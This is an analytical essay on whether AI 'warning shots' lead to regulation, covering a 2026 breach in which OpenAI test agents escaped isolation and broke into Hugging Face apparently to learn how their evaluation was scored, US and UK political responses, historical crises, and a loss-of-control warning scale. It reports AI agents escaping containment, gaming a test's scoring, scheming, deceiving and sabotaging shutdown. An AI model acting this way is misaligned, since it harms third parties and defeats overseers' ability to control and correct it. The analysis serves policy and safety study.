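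METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

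Some described this as a loss of control, and several American politicians called the agents "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected to calling systems "rogue" when they were pursuing a task their developer had assigned. OpenAI had told the agents to attack computer systems, so their behavior can be explained without assuming they had developed hostile aims of their own.

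Khlaaf's objection is about what the agents were trying to do, whereas "loss of control" is about whether OpenAI could contain them. Agents may do what they were trained to do and still escape their developer's control. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until nine days after the attack began. METR's finding also suggests that the agents had strayed from their assignment, since OpenAI presumably did not want them to break into another company to learn how they would be marked.

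Different descriptions of the breach support different remedies. If OpenAI ran a dangerous experiment carelessly, governments could set rules for isolating such tests and make companies pay for the damage. If the breach was an early sign that developers will be unable to control their systems, it is easier to argue for shutdown powers or limits on development. Khlaaf's reading is no more favorable to OpenAI, because it places responsibility on the company instead of the software.

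On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

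As written, the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). A regulator could argue that the agents left the test when they reached Hugging Face's computers. But the bill also applies only to systems that companies offer to others and that earned them at least $500 million in the previous year, and an unreleased model earns nothing. The bill came soon after the breach, but its definitions fit a failure in a commercial product better than one inside a laboratory.

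### The September alarm in Congress

The breach drew its largest response in Congress almost two months after it happened, by which time it was one of several such incidents. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident on 9 September. In the same week, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

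At first a law seemed possible. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control.

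*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which said that recent hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. This is unusually direct evidence of what alarmed two decision-makers. They used the hacks to argue that Congress could not leave testing to the industry. But they had introduced their bill before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and long before the Hugging Face breach, so these incidents did not give them the idea for it.

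Republican leaders were much less alarmed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to take the lead. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that day had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

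The Senate talks centred on a bill by the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published it, but aides said it built on their earlier bill, which had passed committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was also working on it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

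On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Gold had reported momentum six days earlier. Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day.

The talks had stopped by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. It was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

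### The White House accord

Trump signed an accord with AI executives that same day. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their work. The accord is voluntary and left open the possibility of future regulation. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

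Two weeks earlier, Johnson had told reporters that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The accord therefore looks like a response to the September alarm, and one that suited a president who opposed new laws. It turned the self-policing Johnson had recommended into a written promise with outside auditors.

The Senate talks had already stalled when Trump signed the accord, so it cannot explain why they failed. The accord may have made the talks harder to restart, because senators who disliked regulation could now cite it as evidence that the government had already acted. Democrats publicly drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for instance, argued in December that technology billionaires could not reliably police themselves.

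### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that many incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies.

AI was clearly an issue in the elections, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said "AI and data centers" had weighed heavily on their choice. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, give the wording as "crucial or major factor" and use the result to argue that the Senate should make AI a priority. Lau and colleagues similarly suggest that voters gave legislators a mandate on AI policy.

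The poll is weak evidence that voters cared about cyber incidents, because it combined AI and data centres in one answer. Someone angry about a nearby data centre's noise or electricity use would have given the same answer as someone who feared rogue agents, and so would a voter who wanted the jobs a data centre brings. Local opposition to data centres had risen sharply between the Annenberg surveys of spring and summer 2026, while views on regulating AI had barely moved, which suggests that data centres account for part of the NBC result.

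In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", WPXI reports. The poll doesn't show whether that view decided anyone's vote, and it doesn't separate people who were worried about security from those who feared for their jobs. It also came in the month when incidents and warnings filled the news.

After the election, Democrats promised legislation without agreeing on what it should contain. The main proposals include federal safety standards, mandatory incident reporting, independent testing and a kill switch. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu, who supports the kill switch bill, to their fourth-highest leadership post. He wanted to pass the bill before the new Congress met.

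The FRONTIER Act, the most comprehensive bill, shows how hard it will be to agree on a text. The bill, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws and require more disclosure, including about AI systems that help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan's version may please more Democrats but could lose Republican support.

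Democrats also disagreed about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own powers. More than two dozen members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to consult its contacts in industry and intelligence and advise Congress on how to respond. It has no legal powers, but it could help legislators understand the next incident faster.

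The AI measure with the best immediate prospects was motivated by rivalry with China. It was a bipartisan effort to add tighter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill. A scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, strengthened the effort when it broke at the end of October, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding the controls. Members who could not agree on rules for American developers found it easier to agree on keeping chips from China.

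### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Shortly before Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself and were mostly trying to fit it into their other plans. In September, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of human extinction, Burnham acknowledged in the House of Commons that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

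The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attack on the evening of Thursday 26 November. It took some online services down as a precaution and announced the next morning that it had found a "cyber incident" (DWP, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems.

The disruption was easy to notice because the department spends more than any other in Britain, and 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, in August. The department brought in 600 extra staff to answer calls. Its regular payments continued, and it restored the Universal Credit platform on 2 December, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. People making new claims still had to prove their identity by telephone or in person.

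#### What officials claimed about AI's role

Burnham described the attack on 30 November to the Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it was ..."

Downing Street was more careful than Burnham, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, told the Commons that officials believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI. All three statements came on the same day, and only Burnham's second remark treated AI's role as settled.

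The government has not named a suspect, identified the AI tools or said which agency concluded that the attackers used them. It also has not said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The department has found no evidence that anyone took customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the assessment that the attackers used AI as a completed forensic finding.

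Speed is suggestive but not conclusive, because ordinary attack software also works faster than a person can type. The government may have better evidence that it cannot publish during an investigation. Its view also has some support from the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, had seen since September. Burnham told MPs that the agency had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But he gave no breakdown, and organisations may report more AI-assisted attacks partly because they have started to look for them.

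According to the agency, the attackers used weaknesses that were already known, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. This is a serious problem for a large organisation with old computer systems, but much of the remedy is ordinary security work. In January the government had admitted that it would miss its 2030 target for protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses.

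#### From a cyberattack to the control of AI

At the same hearing, Burnham warned MPs of a much larger danger and said the world was at a "tipping point". He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute thought AI companies had come much closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. It was "highly uncertain", but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

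The attack was poor evidence for this larger claim. If criminals or a foreign state used AI tools against the department, the tools did what their users wanted, and only the companies that built them might have lost control of them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* nonetheless presented the attack as a reason to protect people at home, in the middle of an announcement about human control of AI.

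For Burnham the attack and the letter together were a warning shot, since he said he expected something worse. It is harder to tell how much the attack itself contributed, because he also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the Saturday after it and received the institute's letter on the Sunday. His interest was also increasing before the attack. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July.

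Burnham could also rely on advice from a government body, the AI Security Institute, so his warning depended less on the companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

#### What Burnham announced and what is binding

Most of the measures announced on 30 November concern investigation, coordination or diplomacy.

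| Measure | What it involves | Legal force by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews after the attack | An urgent investigation, an expert review at the department and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences | None outside government |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Ministers meet under Burnham to discuss AI's opportunities and dangers | None outside government |
| "Manchester Compact" | An agreement among the G20, a group of large economies, on human control, openness, independent checks and public benefit | None. Burnham hopes to secure it at a summit in November 2027 |
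| International standards | The AI Security Institute publishes proposals for discussion | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential services, data centres and IT suppliers must meet stricter rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours | None until Parliament passes it |

Only the bill would create enforceable duties, and the government had introduced it a year before the attack. It regulates organisations that attackers might target, not the development of AI models. As drafted, it would not cover the Department for Work and Pensions. The government promised an amendment that would only commit it to reviewing whether public services should come under the new rules.

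Before the committee was created, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* had announced an AI taskforce based close to the prime minister, focused on growth and better public services as well as security. Burnham's decision to chair the new committee himself signals more attention from the top of government. The Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures are mainly aimed at defence and at reaching agreement abroad. Burnham asked AI companies to be open about risks and to work with the institute, but he announced no law requiring them to.

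### Why later incidents drew more attention

By the usual measures of harm, the 2025 campaign was at least as serious as the Hugging Face breach. Foreign spies chose about thirty targets and succeeded against several, but the campaign did not produce a response comparable to that of September 2026.

Attribution probably explains part of the difference. The 2025 campaign had human culprits, and American officials already had laws, agencies and habits for dealing with Chinese espionage, so they could respond to it as a China problem. An American company had built the agents that broke into Hugging Face and set their task, and no foreign enemy directed them, so the obvious questions were about the company's models and how it tested them.

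The British attack drew a political reaction because it was so visible. Millions of claimants depended on the affected services, and the victim was the government itself, so Burnham had to answer questions about it within four days, whatever he thought of AI. Attribution cannot explain the reaction, because people probably directed that attack too.

Repetition also seems to have mattered. According to the essay on warning shots, people can be expected to get used to similar events, but Hawley and Blumenthal treated several incidents as a pattern. A single breach can be explained as one company's mistake, but that explanation was less convincing after breaches by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems within a few months. The incidents were still unusual and came close together, so people may not have had time to get used to them.

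The employees' warnings best explain the timing of the reaction in Washington. Solender dates several of the new bipartisan efforts to the week after those warnings, when the Hugging Face breach was already almost two months old. But METR and OpenAI did not publish their reports on the breach until late August, when Congress is normally away, so September was also legislators' first good opportunity to react. The two causes probably reinforced each other, because the incidents made it harder to dismiss the employees' fears about what would come next as speculation.

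Decision-makers were also easier to alarm in 2026. Mythos had led finance ministers to discuss AI hacking in April, and people had used or heard about much more capable agents since the 2025 espionage campaign. If that campaign had come to light in September 2026, it might have caused far more concern. No count of hearings, letters and bills covers all three events in the same way, so this ranking of causes is based on the order of events and on what a few politicians said.

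### Why attention did not produce a federal law

The electoral calendar is the simplest explanation for what happened in September. Legislators had little time before the House recess, and the Senate bill's sponsors had not yet published a text. Members who wanted to delay could let the session end instead of voting against safety.

Little was ready by September, even though almost four years had passed since ChatGPT's release. Hickok and Rotenberg recall that bills on deceptive AI in elections, safeguards for high-risk systems and personal data all failed while Chuck Schumer led the Senate, despite support from both parties. They partly blame his decision to hold nine AI forums behind closed doors in 2023, which left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Hickok and Rotenberg are not neutral, since they objected to the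 closed forums at the time, but the bills' failure is on record whichever explanation is right.

Trump's opposition only partly explains why Congress failed to pass a broad AI safety law, since it also failed to pass one under Biden, who wanted safeguards. Trump's position still mattered, because Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill that their own president called unnecessary. Johnson's recommendation that companies police themselves closely followed Trump's position. Even if Trump had been willing to sign a bill, the two parties would have had to agree on whether it should override state laws, and Cruz had no agreement to put before his committee.

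Solender notes that bipartisan laws now most often follow crises, and gives examples from the Congress that followed the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two of his three examples, the laws on infrastructure and semiconductors, mainly spent money. Coalitions are easier to build for spending than for rules that an industry and the president oppose, so these laws are an uncertain guide to AI legislation. The cyber incidents were also much smaller crises than a pandemic, and members of Congress did not have to explain a hospital closure or bank failure to voters.

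Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote when the new Congress begins in January, which removes one obstacle, but the others remain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic majority will have to persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats could then need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A few Republicans have already proposed limits on AI, but as of early December neither party had settled on a bill to ask them to support.

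## Whether alarm produces lasting rules, and whether to count on it

By the end of 2026 several events had alarmed decision-makers about AI, but few binding rules had followed. People who expect a warning shot to make AI safer rely on four premises, though they seldom spell them out:

1. A warning shot will come before the disaster it warns of.
2. Decision-makers will recognise it as a warning about AI.
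3. They will respond by restraining AI development.
4. The restraint will take effect in time.

All four have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 80%, 60%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that a single event succeeds is then about 14%. If five such events were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. But the events would be connected, because a government with no plan after one scare will probably have none after the next, so the chance of at least one success would be somewhere between 14% and 53%.

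### Whether a warning comes and whether people recognise it

In 2020, Kokotajlo doubted that a warning would come, because he thought a dangerous system would wait until it could win, just as a crew planning a mutiny doesn't hold small rebellions first. Since then, the case for expecting a warning has grown stronger. Companies replace their models often, so a system that expected retraining to change its aims might make a clumsy attempt early. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its chances of winning. The breach of Hugging Face showed that agents can get out of a developer's control without causing a catastrophe.

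However, the systems that people catch may be the ones that are bad at hiding. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at avoiding detection, a year with no detected incidents is poor evidence of safety.

A warning shot would be easiest to recognize if it were unambiguous. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching a model subverting its developer's security to escape would be an adequate warning, because it would show both impressive abilities and clear misalignment. People may also know more beforehand than they seem to. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a shock works by showing people the significance of facts they already have.

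Real events may be much more confusing. In 2025 an American campaigner for a pause in AI development imagined a hospital AI that killed several thousand intensive care patients to reduce costs and suffering. In her scenario, hospitals would report the deaths one at a time. One might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on a different story or lost interest. She may underestimate how quickly investigators would notice that every hospital ran the same software. But the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was much simpler, and AI's exact role in it was still unclear days after the prime minister called it AI-enabled.

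Developers also hold much of the best evidence about their systems' failures and have the most to lose by disclosing it. A company may patch the fault and say nothing, especially if its customers already depend on the product.

### What governments did after five crises

Restraint is hard to assess from AI's short history, because the events of 2022 to 2026 led to a mix of restraint, defence and competition. Older crises have longer records.

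Three Mile Island led to reform in the United States but not to a treaty. AI Impacts notes that the accident reinforced safety regulation already tightening under a federal regulator founded in 1975. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance, putting badly run plants under pressure from the others. Other countries had little reason to seek a treaty, because the accident had exposed faults that Americans could fix by themselves.

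Chernobyl was different because its radiation crossed borders. On 26 April 1986, an explosion and fire at the Soviet plant spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has estimated about 9,000 later cancer deaths, a figure that AI Impacts calls disputed. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

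The speed was impressive, but the conventions were modest. One requires countries to warn others about an accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had something to work from. Neither convention made reactors safer, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994. The nuclear industry meanwhile set up an international association of operators modelled on the American institute of 1979, so Three Mile Island did contribute to international practice after a ten-year delay.

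The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 received the same top international severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. An earthquake and tsunami had cut power to the Japanese plant's cooling systems, which led to hydrogen explosions and a release of radiation. The harm was mostly local. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl were also already in force, which left fewer obvious gaps in the rules.

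The ozone hole led to the strongest treaty of the five, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. It first required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases responsible, and governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out. Countries have now eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990. The earlier Vienna Convention promised research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Governments adopted it in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole, so the hole cannot have prompted it, although AI Impacts lists it among the discovery's results.

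COVID-19 killed far more people than the other four put together, and two earlier outbreaks had already warned governments. After SARS in 2003, they strengthened countries' duty to report diseases. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to many calls for better preparation but no new binding agreement. After COVID-19, members of the WHO decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The WHO cannot enforce it, the United States stayed out, and members postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. About $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending bill, although Congress approved or discussed much smaller sums elsewhere.

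### Five conditions for an international agreement

The newsletter essay cited earlier for the ozone treaty proposes five conditions that help a warning shot lead to an international agreement. The table applies them to the five crises, though several entries are judgement calls.

| Crisis | Institution ready | Cause clear | Harm across borders | Politics favourable | Solution ready | International result |
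|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for domestic use | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | Partly | Non-binding plan in six months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits in 28 months |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty in about five years |

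Cross-border harm is the best-supported factor, because it distinguishes Chernobyl from the other two nuclear accidents. But it clearly isn't enough on its own, since COVID-19 reached almost every country.

There is weaker evidence that a clear cause is necessary. Negotiators of limits on CFCs acted on a strong suspicion that these gases caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists had not yet proved when the negotiations began. The flights that supplied the decisive measurements took place in August and September 1987, while governments were finishing the Montreal Protocol. This is encouraging for AI, where certainty about the cause may take years or never come.

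An institution existed in all five cases, so comparing them cannot show how much having one mattered. The essay argues that without the IAEA, Cold War rivals would first have had to agree on a forum and on experts they both trusted. This is plausible, since the treaty that banned landmines took 14 months even though its supporters had designed a fast process.

"Politics favourable" is the least useful condition, because it is hard to judge without knowing the outcome. Before 1987, few people would have predicted that the Reagan administration would support strong environmental regulation.

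The essay selects only five cases, all well known and with different outcomes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so many other lists of conditions would fit these cases equally well. The essay omits forgotten near misses, after which governments did nothing, and agreements that needed no disaster, such as the treaties on Antarctica and outer space. Its conditions are reasonable suggestions, but they are not a sound basis for calculating the odds of an AI treaty.

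They also omit how much an agreement requires countries to give up. Governments gave up little by promising to report nuclear accidents. They gave up more by limiting CFCs, but companies had substitutes to sell and poorer countries received money to help them comply. A pandemic treaty that made rich countries share vaccines during an emergency would have required some sacrifice from their own voters, and during COVID-19 those countries bought up much of the early supply. By this measure, a duty to tell other countries when an AI system escapes its developer's control looks achievable after an alarming incident. An agreement to stop building more powerful systems looks much harder, because each government would have to give up what it hopes to gain from them.

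Domestic rules are easier to obtain than treaties. The Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed a law phasing in double hulls for tankers. After Chernobyl, Italy held a referendum and closed its nuclear plants. Germany, which had first legislated for a nuclear phase-out in 2002, decided after Fukushima to shut every reactor and did so by 2023. The accident had a less lasting effect in Japan, where it happened. Japan also shut all of its reactors but later reopened some.

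Even a good response may come too late. Chernobyl is the best case for optimism, because governments needed only five months to agree on new international rules. The pandemic treaty took 41 months to negotiate after governments had decided they wanted one. At that pace, AI treaty negotiations that began on the day of ChatGPT's release would have finished in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. A treaty drafted around the systems of 2022 might have done little to address a model that could attack a company's network. National governments can move faster, as the American export directive of June 2026 showed, but that directive lasted only 18 days.

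### Would a disaster curtail AI research?

Two forum posts written in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, give opposite answers. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022) argued that governments would come close to shutting down AI research if a laboratory caused a major disaster. lc reasoned that people treat a pandemic as a natural event, with nobody in particular to punish, whereas an AI disaster, like a nuclear accident, would give them an industry to blame, and Google and Facebook were already unpopular. lc expected a reaction like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government created a large new security department, expanded its intelligence agencies and fought a war in the wrong country.

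lc overstates the effect of Three Mile Island, crediting it with making new American reactors unaffordable when costs and cancellations were already rising. The comparison still shows that an accident with few or no deaths can contribute to lasting restrictions on a whole industry. But lc also thought such an AI disaster unlikely, because a system able to kill millions could probably kill everyone. Someone can therefore accept the prediction about governments and take very little comfort from it.

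A participant in another discussion offered to bet on a similar claim. He imagined a sudden, graphic catastrophe that killed at least a million people in or near the rich world, with AI unmistakably to blame. He gave a chance of more than 75% that almost all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month. He was less confident that it would stop for a year, and put that chance at more than 50%.

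In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, used the pandemic as a test of whether warning shots change policy. In 2021 he had advised people to practice for AI by trying to improve policy on biological risks. He was thinking mainly of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. He thought a ban should be easy to get because governments fund much of the work, few researchers want to do it, no large industry depends on it, and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected governments to do even worse on AI because it has enormous commercial support and the arguments about its dangers are more abstract.

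He considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only small or simple interventions, which he found hard to understand. The second was that the advisers who care about these risks were still young and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with the second, but said anyone relying on it would have to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

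Commenters also objected that governments had responded strongly to the attacks of 2001 and had dealt with other threats before any disaster, for example by repairing computers that could not handle the year 2000, paying to secure former Soviet weapons and starting to track asteroids. They argued that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one, so a single failure is limited evidence. One commenter who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found it surprisingly easy to influence. Another pointed out that legislative campaigns commonly take six to ten years. The campaign to let Medicare, the American health programme for older people, negotiate drug prices took eight years and cost $100 million.

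A defender of Soares replied that he was applying a higher standard. If controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have ever done, handling it as well as they handled the year 2000 problem would still not be enough. The main disagreement is probably about this standard, since the critics list cases in which governments did well and Soares asks whether they would do well enough with AI.

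His test also has a flaw, because nobody has established that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic. Governments' inaction therefore shows that a disaster with a disputed cause may not lead to a ban, which is a narrower conclusion than his. AI Impacts' similar finding is not independent support, because it cites Soares's post.

"Approximately nothing" no longer describes what the United States did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began. It applied only to funding and depends on who is president, so it is far from the global ban that Soares had in mind.

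Both writers could be right. A government might impose heavy costs on AI companies after a disaster, as lc expects, and still fail to make advanced AI safe, as Soares expects.

### Preparing for a response that nobody can predict

The campaigner who imagined the hospital deaths objects to relying on warning shots. She thinks some colleagues hope a small disaster will persuade the public so that they don't have to. She argues that people understand a shocking event only if they already have some idea of what it would mean, and gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She had studied what linguists and computer scientists thought machines could do with language, so the chatbot immediately changed her view of how soon powerful AI might arrive. Within months, she left her field and founded a campaign group.

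Her story shows how much prior knowledge can matter, but she may overstate how many people need it. British ministers changed course within weeks in 2023, after meeting company heads, and few of them had probably spent years thinking about language models. A small number of well-informed advisers may be enough to alarm a government. Wider public understanding probably matters more for keeping rules in place after those advisers and ministers have left.

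Other writers see the uncertainty as the reason to prepare. The benefit of preparation can be written as:

benefit = P(event) × [P(good response | prepared) − P(good response | unprepared)]

If governments were certain to respond well, or certain to respond badly, the two probabilities in brackets would be equal and preparation would achieve nothing. Preparation is most valuable when the response could be either good or bad. If an event had a 50% chance of happening, work that raised the chance of a good response from 20% to 40% would raise the overall chance of an event followed by a good response by ten percentage points.

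One group's plan for the first 72 hours after an event covers who will draft a public explanation, who will brief ministers and which policy they will ask for. Speed matters because early explanations tend to last. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that television viewers were more likely to blame individuals when the news presented a problem as separate incidents, and more likely to blame society or government when it presented a general trend. After an AI accident, a developer would have reason to describe one faulty model and campaigners a fault in the whole industry, and either could be wrong. A group that settles on an explanation before anyone knows the facts could mislead people as badly as a company's press release could.

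### Warning levels agreed before an event

A government could instead decide in advance what evidence would alarm it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), propose a scale for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

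Their method comes from intelligence work. An analyst who fears an invasion first lists the signs that would precede it, such as troops moving fuel to the border, and then watches for them. The listed signs are indicators, and an actual sighting is an indication. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing obedient
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
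- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring access, money or other resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradually drifting away from intended behaviour

They then define five warning levels above a normal baseline.

| Level | Main tests |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
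| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed products, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in deployed products with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

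In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that Level 3 differs from Level 4 in whether people can still reverse the problem. They can intervene and correct course at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

The scale addresses part of Gwern's complaint that people recognise warning shots only after becoming convinced, because officials would agree on the tests beforehand. It could also counter habituation by turning a gradual change into an event, such as a move from Level 2 to Level 3. In experiments, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw climate change as more urgent when they learned whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a curve of temperatures.

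But the levels are hard to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which suggests Level 1. They got past the barriers meant to isolate them and harmed another company, which suggests Level 4. OpenAI then contained them, so by Verma's test of reversibility the breach was no higher than Level 3. Careful officials could therefore disagree about the level, and the scale has no rule for who decides.

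Some indicators are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure computer code as an example of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Programmers use AI coding tools every day, so if the indicator is read literally, ordinary bad code would already put the world at Level 3, the same level as much more worrying behaviour. In another of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 trials, but this counts only towards Level 1 because it happened in a controlled experiment.

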